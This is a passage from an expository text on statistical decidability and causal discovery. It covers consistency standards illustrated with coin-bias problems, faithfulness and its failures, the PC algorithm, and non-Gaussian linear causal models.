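- A method is *pointwise consistent* if, for every situation *s* and every ε > 0, there is a sample size N such that P_s(M_n = A_s) > 1 − ε for all *n* ≥ N. The N may depend on *s*.
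- A question is *progressively solvable* if, for every α > 0, some pointwise consistent method satisfies P_s(M_m = A_s) > P_s(M_n = A_s) − α for every situation *s* and all sample sizes *n* < *m*.
- A question is *statistically decidable* if, for every α > 0, some pointwise consistent method satisfies P_s(M_n is a wrong answer) ≤ α for every situation *s* and every sample size *n*. Suspending judgement does not count as a wrong answer.
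- A method is *uniformly consistent* if, for every ε > 0, there is one sample size N such that P_s(M_n = A_s) > 1 − ε for every situation *s* and all *n* ≥ N.

Pointwise and uniform consistency differ only in whether the required sample size N may depend on the situation. A pointwise consistent method will have a 95% chance of being right at some sample size, but the inquirer may have no way to work out that size because she doesn't know which situation she is in.

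Pointwise consistency also allows absurd behaviour. A pointwise consistent method is still pointwise consistent if we change it to pick an answer at random until the sample reaches 100,000, because only its behaviour on larger and larger samples counts. A researcher with 50,000 observations would then get a random answer. A 5% bound on the chance of a wrong answer excludes this method, since with two possible answers a random guess is wrong half the time. Uniform consistency does not exclude random guessing on small samples either, but an inquirer with a uniformly consistent method can calculate the sample size N she needs and suspend judgement until she reaches it. That is why a question with a uniformly consistent method is always statistically decidable.

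Statistical decidability in turn implies progressive solvability. It follows from the theorems below that every statistically decidable question has some method that avoids large drops in its chance of being right. But not every method with a small chance of error makes steady progress. A method might have a 90% chance of giving the right answer after 100 flips and then suspend judgement after 200. Its chance of error could stay tiny while its chance of being right fell sharply.

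### When a larger sample makes things worse

Genin cares about such drops because they matter for replication. Suppose researchers test a new migraine drug on 100 patients, using a method with a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement, and they detect one. A second team repeats the trial with 150 patients, but at that size the method's chance is only 40%. The second team exposes more people to possible side effects and has a lower chance of finding the truth.

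Standard statistical tests can behave like this. Consider a test that declares a coin biased towards heads when the number of heads is so high that a fair coin would reach it at most 5% of the time. Here is its chance of detecting a coin that lands heads 80% of the time:

| Flips | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads needed | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Chance of detecting the bias | 33% | 26% | 21% | 50% |

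With five, six or seven flips, only all heads is rare enough for the test to reject the null hypothesis, and all heads becomes less likely with each added flip. With eight flips, the test can also reject it when one flip lands tails.

Ideally the chance of a right answer would never fall as the sample grows, but for many questions this is impossible. Suppose a method's chance of wrongly calling a fair coin biased shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If that chance is 4% after 100 flips, it must fall to, say, 1% at some larger sample size. A very slightly biased coin gives almost the same results as a fair one at both sizes, so the method's chance of calling this coin biased, which is the right answer, also falls from about 4% to about 1%. Genin therefore asks only that such drops stay below a chosen bound. He proves that for every statistically refutable hypothesis and every bound, however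 small, some method keeps both these drops and its chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis below that bound.

### How many flips does it take?

The share of heads in *n* flips typically differs from the coin's true chance of heads by about 1/(2√*n*). That is 5 percentage points after 100 flips and half a point after 10,000, so detecting a small bias takes a large sample. Statisticians often plan for a two-sided test with a 5% chance of calling a fair coin biased in either direction and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists. This takes roughly 2/δ² flips, where δ is the difference between the coin's chance of heads and one half.

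Telling a fair coin from one with a 60% chance of heads takes about 200 flips. For a 51% chance it takes about 20,000, and for 50.1%, about two million. An inquirer who knows that any bias would be at least ten percentage points can therefore work out in advance how many flips she needs, but if the bias can be arbitrarily small, no number chosen in advance is enough.

At some sample sizes, no test beats guessing in every case, even if no possible bias is small. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 40% or 60% chance of heads, and the inquirer flips it once. If she calls heads a sign of bias, she does worse than chance on the 40% coin, and if she calls tails a sign of bias, she does worse on the 60% coin. An equal mixture of the two biased coins gives heads half the time, as a fair coin does. With two flips she can do slightly better than chance, because the flips agree 50% of the time if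 the coin is fair and 52% of the time if it is biased. Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, work out exactly when a test can beat chance against every possibility. Their condition compares mixtures of the distributions under each hypothesis as well as the distributions themselves.

### Two coins

Genin and Mayo-Wilson use two coins to show that the four standards differ. An inquirer can flip both coins as often as she likes and wants to know which, if either, is biased. How well she can do depends on what she already knows.

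| Background knowledge | Question | Strongest standard she can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one coin is biased, by at least a known amount | Which one? | Uniform consistency |
| Exactly one coin is biased, perhaps very slightly | Which one? | Statistical decidability |
| At most one coin is biased | Which one, if either? | Progressive solvability |
| None | Is the number of biased coins odd or even? | Pointwise consistency |

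**One biased coin with a known minimum bias.** Suppose the biased coin's chance of heads is at least ten percentage points from 50%. The inquirer flips each coin 1,000 times and names the one whose share of heads is further from 50%. She errs only if the fair coin's share strays at least five points from 50%, or the biased coin's share strays at least five points from its chance of heads towards 50%. The chance that either happens is less than 3%, whichever coin is biased and however large its bias. She can make the chance of error as small as she likes by flipping more, so the method is uniformly consistent.

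**One biased coin with no minimum bias.** No sample size is enough. If she plans a million flips of each coin, the biased one may have a 50.0001% chance of heads. The data will look almost the same whichever coin is biased, so she can do little better than guess.

She can still decide the question by waiting. Suppose she *flags* a coin after *n* flips if its share of heads differs from one half by more than the margin

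t_n = √( ln(π²*n*² / 3α) / 2*n* ).

*The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* uses a margin of this kind. With α = 5%, the margin is about 9.5 percentage points after 1,000 flips, 1.2 points after 100,000 and 0.4 points after a million. It shrinks slowly enough that her chance of flagging a fair coin after *n* flips is at most 6α/(π²*n*²). These bounds add up to α over all sample sizes, so her chance of ever flagging a fair coin is at most α. But because the margin shrinks to zero, she will eventually flag any biased coin. An ordinary test with a fixed 5% error rate would not work, because its chance of flagging a fair coin would stay near 5% at every sample size.

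If she has flagged exactly one coin, she names it. Otherwise, she suspends judgement. She can be wrong only if she has flagged the fair coin, so her chance of a wrong answer never exceeds α. According to *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026), being able to return an inconclusive verdict may be particularly useful for telling cause from effect.

If at most one coin is biased, there are now three possible answers, because both coins may be fair. This extra possibility makes the question undecidable. If both coins are fair, a pointwise consistent method must at some sample size output "neither" with a chance of, say, 95%. If one coin is biased by a small enough amount, the method will wrongly output "neither" at that sample size with a chance of almost 95%.

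The question is still progressively solvable. The inquirer says "neither" until she flags a coin, and then names that coin. (If she flags both, she suspends judgement.) To avoid large drops in her chance of being right, she can limit updates to widely spaced checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, she has less than a 5% chance of flagging a coin whose bias is below some small threshold. She puts the second checkpoint late enough to have more than a 95% chance of flagging any coin whose bias is at or above that threshold. Between the two checkpoints, her chance of flagging a biased coin cannot fall by more than 5 points, because it starts below 5% if the bias is under the threshold and ends above 95% otherwise. She chooses the later checkpoints in the same way. False alarms about the other coin can reduce her chance of being right a little more, which she can allow for by using slightly stricter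 bounds.

**An odd or even number of biased coins.** Finally, suppose neither, one or both of the coins may be biased. The inquirer can flag coins as before and report whether she has flagged an odd or even number. This method is pointwise consistent, but its answer can change from right to wrong. Suppose the first coin has a 52% chance of heads and the second 50.1%, so the true answer is "even".

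| Flips of each coin | 1,000 | 100,000 | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin (52%) | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Second coin (50.1%) | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Answer | Even (right) | Odd (wrong) | Even (right) |

Each entry is what will almost certainly happen. After 1,000 flips, she is right only because she has missed both biases.

No other pointwise consistent method can avoid this. If both coins are fair, the method must return "even" with a high chance at some sample size. We can give the first coin a bias so small that this remains true. Exactly one coin is now biased, so at some larger sample size the method must return "odd" with a high chance. We can then give the second coin a bias so small that it hardly affects the method's chances at either size. The true answer is "even" again, but the method's chance of returning it falls from nearly 1 at the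 smaller size to nearly 0 at the larger. This drop is the statistical version of changing one's mind from a truth to a falsehood. We can find such biases for any pointwise consistent method, so the question is not progressively solvable.

### Closeness of distributions

All these arguments use the fact that, at a fixed sample size, a method behaves almost identically in two situations that are close enough. Two coins are close if they have nearly the same chance of heads. To extend the arguments to other kinds of data, we need a general notion of closeness between distributions, which the *weak topology* provides. A sequence of distributions P₁, P₂, P₃, … *converges weakly* to P if Pₙ(E) tends to P(E) for every event E whose boundary has probability zero under P.

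The condition about boundaries reflects the limits of measurement. Suppose a machine makes rods exactly 2 cm long, and other machines make rods of 2.1 cm, 2.01 cm, 2.001 cm and so on. These lengths approach 2 cm, but the event "the rod is at most 2 cm long" has probability 1 for the first machine and 0 for all the others. The definition ignores this event because the first machine's rods lie exactly on its boundary, and no ruler of finite precision can show that a rod is exactly 2 cm long rather than slightly longer.

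In the raven problem, the verifiable hypotheses are the open sets of a topology. For random samples, *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* proves that, under mild conditions, the weak topology is the only topology whose open sets are exactly the statistically verifiable hypotheses. These conditions hold for coin flips and for measurements that follow a smooth distribution, such as a bell curve. "The coin is biased" is open, for example, because any coin close enough to a biased coin is also biased.

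### What the theorems rule out

The *closure* of an answer A, written cl(A), contains every distribution in A and every distribution to which some sequence in A converges weakly. In the two-coin problem, the closure of "only the first coin is biased" includes the case in which both coins are fair, because the first coin's bias can be as small as we like.

If the closures of two answers A and B overlap, no method is uniformly consistent. Suppose that a distribution P belongs to both closures and that a uniformly consistent method exists. Then at some sample size, the method returns A with a chance above 2/3 under every distribution in A, and returns B with a chance above 2/3 under every distribution in B. Some distributions in A are as close to P as we like, so at that sample size the method's chance of returning A under P must be at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, its chance of returning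 B under P must also be at least 2/3. But the two chances cannot add up to more than 1, so no such method exists.

The distribution P need not be possible to rule out a uniform guarantee. If exactly one of two coins is biased, the inquirer knows that they are not both fair, but the case where both are fair still belongs to both closures. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, prove the converse for coins and similar problems, that if the closures of two answers do not overlap, a uniformly consistent method exists. With an instrument of fixed precision, this can fail unless the range of possible values is limited. Suppose a quantity is either a whole number *k* greater than 1 or *k* + 1/*k*. The two closures do not overlap, but as *k* grows the gap becomes too small for any given instrument to detect.

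**Statistical decidability.** A question is statistically decidable if and only if no answer overlaps the closure of another. The closures of two answers may overlap, but only in distributions that the inquirer has excluded. If she knows that a coin is not exactly fair, she can decide whether it favours heads or tails. If the coin may be fair, she cannot decide between "the chance of heads is at most one half" and "the chance is more than one half", because a fair coin belongs to the first answer and to the closure of the second. Boeken and colleagues prove that some pointwise consistent method still keeps its chance of error below a chosen bound whenever the first answer is true.

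**Progressive solvability.** A question is progressively solvable if we can order its answers so that none overlaps the closure of an earlier one. When at most one coin is biased, the order "neither", "first coin", "second coin" works. The closure of "neither" contains only the case where both coins are fair, and "second coin" does not overlap the closure of "first coin". An inquirer can then begin with "neither" and move on only when the data give her reason to, much as the ornithologist begins with "all ravens are black". If a question is statistically decidable, no answer overlaps the closure of any other, so every order works and the question is progressively solvable.

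In the odd-or-even problem, neither order of the two answers meets the ordering condition. Two fair coins belong to "even" and to the closure of "odd", while a single biased coin belongs to "odd" and to the closure of "even". This alone does not prove that progressive solution is impossible, because the condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary. The impossibility follows from the argument above, in which the method is first right and then wrong.

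**Success in the limit.** In *A Topological Criterion for Hypothesis Testing*, Dembo and Peres (1994) give a sufficient condition for there to be a method that, with probability 1, makes only finitely many errors. The condition is that no two answers share a distribution and each answer is a countable union of sets closed in the weak topology. This resembles the characterisation theorem for ravens and swans, in which each answer had to be a countable disjunction of refutable hypotheses.

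A method that makes only finitely many errors, with probability 1, exists exactly when a pointwise consistent method does, even though pointwise consistency requires only that the chance of error tend to zero as the sample grows. Given a pointwise consistent method, we can divide a large sample into short blocks, apply the method to each block and take the majority answer. A million observations, for example, make about 77,000 blocks of 13. We lengthen the blocks slowly as the sample grows, so that eventually the method is more likely than not to be right on each block. The majority's chance of error then shrinks so fast that its sum over all sample sizes is finite, which implies that, with probability 1, the errors eventually stop.

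A question can meet the condition even if no method can bound its chance of error. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either a fraction or a fraction plus √2 (such as √2 − 1, about 0.414), and we want to know which. Each answer covers a countable set of values, and a single value is a closed set, so the question is solvable in the limit. But every value under one answer is a limit of values under the other, so no method can bound its chance of error under either answer.

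Some questions fail even this weakest standard. In 1973 Cover considered whether a coin's chance of heads is rational or irrational. The distribution of the data determines the answer, so the answer is identifiable, yet no method is pointwise consistent. Any method that converges to the right answer for every rational chance fails for some irrational one. To find it, list the rational numbers between 0 and 1, and start with a coin whose chance of heads is one of them. At some sample size the method must say "rational" with a chance above 90%, and it will do the same for all coins in a narrow enough interval around that value. Inside this interval, choose a smaller one that leaves out the first number on the list, and pick a rational number within it. At some larger sample size the method must say "rational" with a chance above 90% for this coin too, and for all coins in a still narrower interval.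 Repeat this, leaving out the next number on the list each time. The intervals close in on a number that is not on the list and is therefore irrational, but for a coin with that chance of heads the method says "rational" with a chance above 90% at infinitely many sample sizes.

Cover found that a method can succeed for every fraction and for every irrational number outside a set of total length zero. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that this standard is asymmetric, since it allows failures only for irrationals. Dembo and Peres use a standard that allows no failures.

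Dembo and Peres's condition is not necessary without further assumptions, however, as they show with an example. Suppose a quantity has a fixed value and an instrument reads it off exactly. A single observation then settles whether the value is rational, although the set of irrational values is not a countable union of closed sets. Boeken and colleagues exclude such cases by considering only methods that can be carried out with measurements of finite precision. For two competing answers, the condition is then necessary and sufficient, whatever the distributions.

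## Which causal structures can data tell apart?

The theorems about coins also apply to causes, once we know which distributions each causal graph can produce. Researchers usually connect graphs with distributions through the *Markov condition*, which requires each variable to be independent of its non-effects given its direct causes.

Suppose that rain and fertiliser both affect the size of a region's wheat harvest, and that the harvest affects the price of wheat. The harvest is the only direct cause of the price, so the Markov condition requires the price to be independent of rain and fertiliser, given the harvest. Among years with equally large harvests, knowing the rainfall doesn't help us predict the price. Rain and fertiliser have no causes in the graph, so they must be independent even if we hold nothing fixed.

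The condition rests on the idea that two variables are dependent only if one affects the other or they have a common cause. It can therefore fail when a graph leaves out a common cause. If the seaside town had not recorded the temperature, for instance, its graph could not account for the dependence between ice cream sales and swimming accidents. So researchers often assume that they have recorded every common cause of the variables they study. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, points out that without some condition of this kind we could infer nothing about causes from probabilities, because we could not say which distributions fit a causal hypothesis.

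### How a graph entails independences

Three variables in a row can form three patterns, which Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, describe as follows:

- a *chain*, A → B → C, such as rain, harvest and price;
- a *fork*, A ← B → C, such as ice cream sales, temperature and accidents;
- a *collider*, A → B ← C, such as rain, harvest and fertiliser.

The patterns differ as they did for coffee, sleep and anxiety. In a chain or a fork, A and C are normally dependent, but independent if we hold B fixed. In a collider, A and C are independent, but normally dependent if we hold B or an effect of B fixed. For instance, rain and fertiliser are normally dependent among years with the same wheat price, because the price carries information about the harvest.

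These facts combine into a rule called *d-separation*, which works for graphs of any size. A set S of variables held fixed blocks a path between two other variables if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its effects is in S. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that if S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S in every distribution that satisfies the Markov condition.

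### Graphs that no observations can separate

Suppose a survey finds that loneliness and depression are dependent, but independent given insomnia. Loneliness may cause insomnia, which causes depression, or insomnia may cause both loneliness and depression. A programme to reduce loneliness would reduce depression only in the first case.

The survey cannot settle the question, because the chain and the fork can produce exactly the same distributions. If *a*, *b* and *c* are levels of loneliness, insomnia and depression, the chain produces distributions of the form P(*a*)P(*b*|*a*)P(*c*|*b*). Since P(*a*)P(*b*|*a*) and P(*b*)P(*a*|*b*) both equal P(*a*, *b*), we can rewrite this as P(*b*)P(*a*|*b*)P(*c*|*b*), which is the form the fork produces. The reversed chain, from depression to insomnia to loneliness, can also produce exactly these distributions.

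The collider, in which loneliness and depression both cause insomnia, instead implies that loneliness and depression are independent when we hold nothing fixed. The survey therefore counts against it.

Graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they entail exactly the same conditional independences. The 25 causal graphs on three variables fall into 11 groups:

| Links between the three variables | Graphs | Groups of Markov equivalent graphs |
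|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3, each with two graphs |
| Two | 12 | 3 with two chains and a fork, and 3 with a single collider |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

*Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) recalls a simple test for graphs of any size, then extends it. Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders A → B ← C in which A and C are not linked. If there are no hidden common causes and effects may depend on their causes in any way, Markov equivalent graphs can also produce exactly the same distributions. Any method can then find at most the right group of equivalent graphs, and the groups can be large. If a study has ten variables and every pair is linked, there are 3,628,800 possible graphs, one for each order of the variables, and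 they are all equivalent.

### Causes that cancel

Under the Markov condition, a distribution must have every independence the graph entails, but it may have others. A graph that links every pair of variables entails none, so no data can refute it. To exclude such graphs, researchers usually add *faithfulness*, which requires that the distribution have no independences beyond those the graph entails.

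Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives the example of someone who opens a window in a house with a thermostat. Cold air comes in, the thermostat turns up the heating, and the room stays at the same temperature.

Let X be how far the window is open, Y the heating and Z the room temperature, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that

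Y = 0.5X + U and Z = 0.6Y − 0.3X + V,

where U and V are independent Gaussian noise, that is, noise that follows a bell curve, with variances 0.75 and 0.73. Because the variables have variance 1, their correlations are easy to work out:

- X and Y have correlation 0.5.
- X and Z have correlation 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, because the effect through the heating exactly offsets the direct effect.
- Y and Z have correlation 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45.

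Now suppose instead that X and Z are independent causes of Y, with

Y = 0.5X + 0.45Z + W,

where W is Gaussian noise with variance 0.5475. The correlation between X and Y is again 0.5, the correlation between Y and Z is 0.45, and X and Z are uncorrelated. Means, variances and correlations completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models produce exactly the same data.

The models predict different effects of turning up the heating by one unit by hand. The room warms by 0.6 in the first model and not at all in the second. We know from experience of houses that the second model is absurd, since it implies that warmth makes the heating run harder. But a method that uses only the three columns of numbers and assumes faithfulness will choose the second model, because the first contains an independence that its graph does not entail.

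Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes call a failure like this *undetectable*, since the data are faithful to a wrong graph. Other failures can be detected. Suppose the window cools the room only by creating a draught, and we also measure the draught. If the two paths cancel, the window and the temperature are independent when we hold nothing fixed. Under faithfulness, this implies that the heating and the draught are colliders. But the window and the temperature are also independent when we hold the heating and the draught fixed, which implies that these are not colliders. No graph is faithful to such data, so a careful researcher can tell that faithfulness has failed. Zhang and Spirtes proved that every failure of faithfulness can be detected from data if there are no cancellations among three variables that are all linked to one another, as in the original example.

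Faithfulness can also fail without any cancellation. In an example from Michael McDermott that Weinberger discusses, a dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so the terrorist detonates a bomb with the left hand. The bite affects how the terrorist presses the button, and pressing it affects whether the bomb explodes. But the bite doesn't change the chance of an explosion, and this failure of faithfulness is detectable.

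### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour designed the PC algorithm, named after their first names, to find the right group of Markov equivalent graphs. It assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Suppose we have recorded rain, fertiliser, harvests and prices for so many years that we know exactly which independences hold, but we do not know the graph. The algorithm then works in four steps.

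1. **Link every pair of variables.** Four variables have six links.
2. **Remove the link between any two variables that are independent, given some set of others.** The algorithm first holds nothing fixed, then one variable, then two, and so on. Rain and fertiliser are independent straight away, so it removes their link. Given the harvest, the price is independent of rain and of fertiliser, so it removes those two links as well. The three remaining links join the harvest to each of the other variables.
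3. **Find the colliders.** Rain and fertiliser are not linked to each other, but both are linked to the harvest. They were independent without holding the harvest fixed, so the harvest must be a collider, and the algorithm draws arrows into it from both. Rain and the price became independent only given the harvest, so the harvest is not a collider between them.
4. **Direct any other link that can point only one way.** An arrow from the price to the harvest would make the harvest a collider between rain and the price, which step 3 has excluded. The arrow must therefore run from the harvest to the price.

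In this example the algorithm finds every arrow. If we had no records of fertiliser, it would find the links between rain and harvest and between harvest and price, but it could not tell which way either one points, because the two chains and the fork are equivalent.

Step 2 relies on both the Markov condition and faithfulness. If two variables are not linked, the Markov condition guarantees that they are independent given the direct causes of one of them, so the search will eventually find a set that makes them independent. If they are linked, faithfulness guarantees that no such set exists, so the algorithm never removes a link it should keep. When faithfulness fails, as in the house with the thermostat, the algorithm removes the link between window and temperature at the start of step 2, makes the heating a collider in step 3, and returns the wrong graph.

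Zhu and colleagues warn that a single wrong result from an independence test can affect the whole graph, and that the output can depend on the order of the variables in the data. A variant called PC-stable reduces this order dependence by finishing all the tests with conditioning sets of a given size before it removes any links.

### How probable is an exact cancellation?

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines defended faithfulness in their 1993 book with a theorem about linear models with Gaussian noise. If we write *a*, *b* and *c* for the three effects in the house (0.5, 0.6 and −0.3), the window and the temperature are uncorrelated exactly when *ab* + *c* = 0. The combinations of effects that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. Spirtes and colleagues proved that for any graph the unfaithful combinations have *measure zero*, which generalizes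 having no volume. Weinberger compares the chance of choosing one with the chance of hitting a line on a dartboard with an infinitely thin dart.

In *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, Meek (1995) proved the same for variables with finitely many values, and his proof covers both cases. Each independence that the graph does not entail holds only if the parameters satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Some parameters violate that equation, so its solutions have measure zero. A graph with finitely many variables has only finitely many possible independences, so the unfaithful parameters together also have measure zero. If the parameters came from any smooth probability distribution, they would be unfaithful with probability zero.

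Boeken and colleagues extend the defence beyond these two families. There is no natural notion of volume for the set of all distributions that a graph allows, so they use a topological notion. They measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. They prove that the faithful distributions are *open*, meaning that a small enough change to a faithful distribution leaves it faithful, and *dense*, meaning that there are faithful distributions as close as we like to any unfaithful one. They conclude that faithful distributions are typical. But typical in this sense does not mean probable, as the dispute over Belot's argument about swans showed, so we can infer less from their result than from Meek's theorem about how often researchers will meet a violation.

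Meek's theorem covers only exact cancellation. Meek himself suggested that the interesting problems for learning from samples come from near violations, which do not have measure zero.

### Systems that stay in balance

The measure-zero defence assumes that nothing pushes the parameters towards cancellation. Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover objected that policymakers often push them that way. In an example by the philosopher Daniel Steel, a city improves its roads, expects people to drive faster, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths from rising. The objection fits Cartwright's broader view that causal systems differ and a method that works for one may not work for another.

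Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, makes a similar case about evolution. Rational numbers have measure zero among the real numbers, but we meet them all the time because we do not choose numbers at random. Similarly, biologists study organisms that have survived, often because opposing processes inside them are in balance, rather than randomly chosen systems.

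Some sea slugs, for example, live in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes with the tides. They can seal themselves off from the water, and two kinds of pump in their muscle cells jointly keep the balance of ions steady. The salt outside affects the salt inside in several ways, but the two are statistically independent over the whole range of conditions in which the slugs live, because slugs whose mechanisms were badly matched would have died. Biologists already know that outside salt matters to slugs, but someone relying on the probabilities alone would wrongly conclude that it has no effect on the salt inside.

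Andersen says that the measure-zero proof assumes that all parameter values are equally probable. Meek's version allows any smooth distribution, including one with a sharp peak at perfect balance. To refute it, natural selection would have to produce exact balance with positive probability. But Andersen's second argument does not require exact balance. Measurements can make an almost balanced system look exactly balanced, and scientists who do not yet know the graph cannot distinguish the two cases.

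Steel replied to the policy example by giving two conditions that would guarantee a cancellation. The city must be able to push the effects towards the values it wants, and nothing else may push them away at random. A city that hires police in round numbers and knows the effect of speeding only roughly will miss the exact value. But it may come close, so Steel's reply works better against exact cancellation than near cancellation.

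Weinberger gives a different reply. If a city adjusts policing to offset the effect of faster driving, then whatever makes speeding dangerous there affects both deaths and the city's decision about policing, which in turn affects speeding. The three-variable graph therefore omits a common cause of speeding and deaths, and researchers were already supposed to include common causes. Once they record the city's decision, faithfulness fails only if the effects cancel for every decision the city could have made, including doing nothing. On this view, the evolutionary examples involve a selected sample. If biologists could also study the organisms that died because their mechanisms were out of balance, the independence would disappear.

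This defends faithfulness as a principle about complete sets of variables, but it does little to help a researcher with data on roads, speeding and deaths from a single city, or a biologist who cannot collect data on extinct slugs. The independence in their data still misleads the PC algorithm, whichever assumption they think has failed.

Some balancing systems have no cancelling paths. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, studies the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing a valve when the engine runs too fast. He argues that the usual defences of faithfulness do not cover such devices and that we should expect such violations to be widespread. He does not think these violations undermine causal inference, because models at different time scales can still represent the causes correctly. But this requires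 data from the right time scale. In the trial-and-error version of Steel's example, a city hires police until deaths return to their old level, and someone who measures deaths only at the end will find no effect of the better roads.

### When the noise is not Gaussian

The two models of the house produce the same data because means, variances and correlations fully determine a Gaussian distribution. Other distributions have further features, and in linear models these can reveal which way an arrow points.

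Coin flips show why. Suppose X is 1 or −1, each with probability one half, and Y = X + U, where U is another independent flip of the same kind. The noise U is independent of the cause X. If Y were the cause instead, X would have to equal some multiple of Y plus noise that is independent of Y. The best-fitting multiple is one half, which leaves a remainder of X − Y/2:

| X | U | Y | X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
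| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The remainder is uncorrelated with Y but not independent of it, since it is 0 whenever Y is 2 or −2 and never 0 when Y is 0. So Y cannot be the cause. With Gaussian noise the remainder would have been independent of Y, and both directions would have fitted.

Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2005), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, proved that the distribution of any number of variables determines the whole causal graph and the size of every effect if each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus independent, continuous, non-Gaussian noise, and there are no hidden common causes. Their proof uses *independent component analysis*, which recovers independent signals from mixtures of them. Here the signals are the noise terms, and the mixtures are the variables.

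A later method, *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011), follows the logic of the coin example more closely. It looks for a variable that is independent of what remains of each other variable after subtracting the best linear prediction based on the first. Such a variable has no causes among the others, so it comes first in the causal order. The method then subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats the search. The proof uses a theorem from the 1950s by Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich. If two sums of independent terms are independent of each other, then any term that appears in both must be Gaussian.

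This method does not need faithfulness. In the house, the window and the temperature are uncorrelated, so either might come first in the causal order. But the temperature is Z = 0.6U + V, and when we predict the heating from it, the residual is 0.5X + 0.73U − 0.45V. The temperature and the residual both contain U and V, so they are dependent unless U and V are both Gaussian. If either is non-Gaussian, the temperature cannot come first, and we can rule out the collider that the PC algorithm wrongly inferred.

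In exchange, the researcher must assume linearity. Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues note that data can sometimes refute the assumptions, for instance when no causal order fits the estimated effects, but can never fully confirm them. They recommend using the method to make educated guesses for experimenters to check.

### Hidden common causes

If there may be hidden common causes, the distribution no longer determines the graph, even with non-Gaussian noise. Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2006) proved in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models* that only finitely many linear models fit the distribution, once we ignore hidden variables that make no difference to the observed ones.

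The smallest example has two observed variables and a hidden variable L that affects both:

X = L + U and Y = 0.5X + 0.4L + V.

One unit of L raises X by 1 and Y by 0.9, while one unit of U raises X by 1 and Y by 0.5. Independent component analysis can find these two sources and their effects, but not which is the hidden variable and which is the noise in X. Swapping their roles gives a second model with the same distribution, in which Y = 0.9X − 0.4L + V. The effect of X on Y is therefore either 0.5 or 0.9, and no amount of data can determine which.

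Suppose X has no effect on Y, so that Y = 0.4L + V. Swapping the roles gives Y = 0.4X − 0.4L + V, in which X affects Y but the hidden variable's two effects on Y cancel exactly. Hoyer and colleagues exclude such models by assuming faithfulness, which here means that effects never cancel. Without that assumption, the data could not even show whether X affects Y.

For larger graphs, researchers long lacked a general test of which ones linear non-Gaussian data can separate when variables are hidden. Most methods assumed something about the hidden variables, for example that each has several observed effects of its own. Dai and colleagues found a test that needs no such assumption and allows feedback loops. They also give a procedure that lists every graph equivalent to a given one. For one of their ten-variable graphs, the list contains 17, 872 or 1,024 graphs, depending on which two variables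 are hidden. For five variables, two of them hidden, they count 480,640 graphs that cannot be reduced to ones with fewer variables. These fall into 783 groups of equivalent graphs, averaging about 600 graphs each.

Their algorithm recovers the right group if independent component analysis works perfectly and nothing cancels by coincidence. They present it mainly as a proof that recovery is possible, since the version of the analysis that allows for hidden variables is hard to use in practice. However, when they tried two existing methods on graphs that broke the methods' assumptions, both got more than half of the arrows wrong, even with perfect test results.

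Partial knowledge of the graph can be enough for data to determine particular effects. Suppose a cigarette tax affects babies' birth weight only by changing how much mothers smoke, while hidden factors such as diet may affect both smoking and birth weight. If the effects are linear and the tax does affect smoking, the effect of smoking on birth weight is the covariance of tax and birth weight divided by the covariance of tax and smoking. *Parameter Identification in Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models Under General Confounding* (Tramontano, Drton and Etesami, 2024) gives an exact test of which effects the distribution determines when the graph is known, for all but exceptional parameters. The test allows the hidden factors to act in any way, linear or not.

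Data can determine more of the causal structure if feedback is the only complication. *Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (Madaleno, Pereira and Markham, 2026) considers linear non-Gaussian systems with loops but no hidden common causes. Data may not determine which way the effects run around a loop, but they do determine which variables belong to the same loop and how the loops and the remaining variables affect one another. This result does not require faithfulness either.

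### What experiments add

When an experimenter sets a variable at random, nothing else in the system affects it, so the arrows into it disappear, while the arrows out of it remain. If we could randomise loneliness in the earlier example, depression would respond if the true graph is the chain from loneliness to depression, but not if it is the fork.

Randomising the window in the house would teach us nothing, because the window has no causes in either model and the data would be the same as before. If we randomise the heating instead, we remove the path from the window through the heating. The window and the temperature are then negatively correlated if the first model is true, and still independent if the second is.

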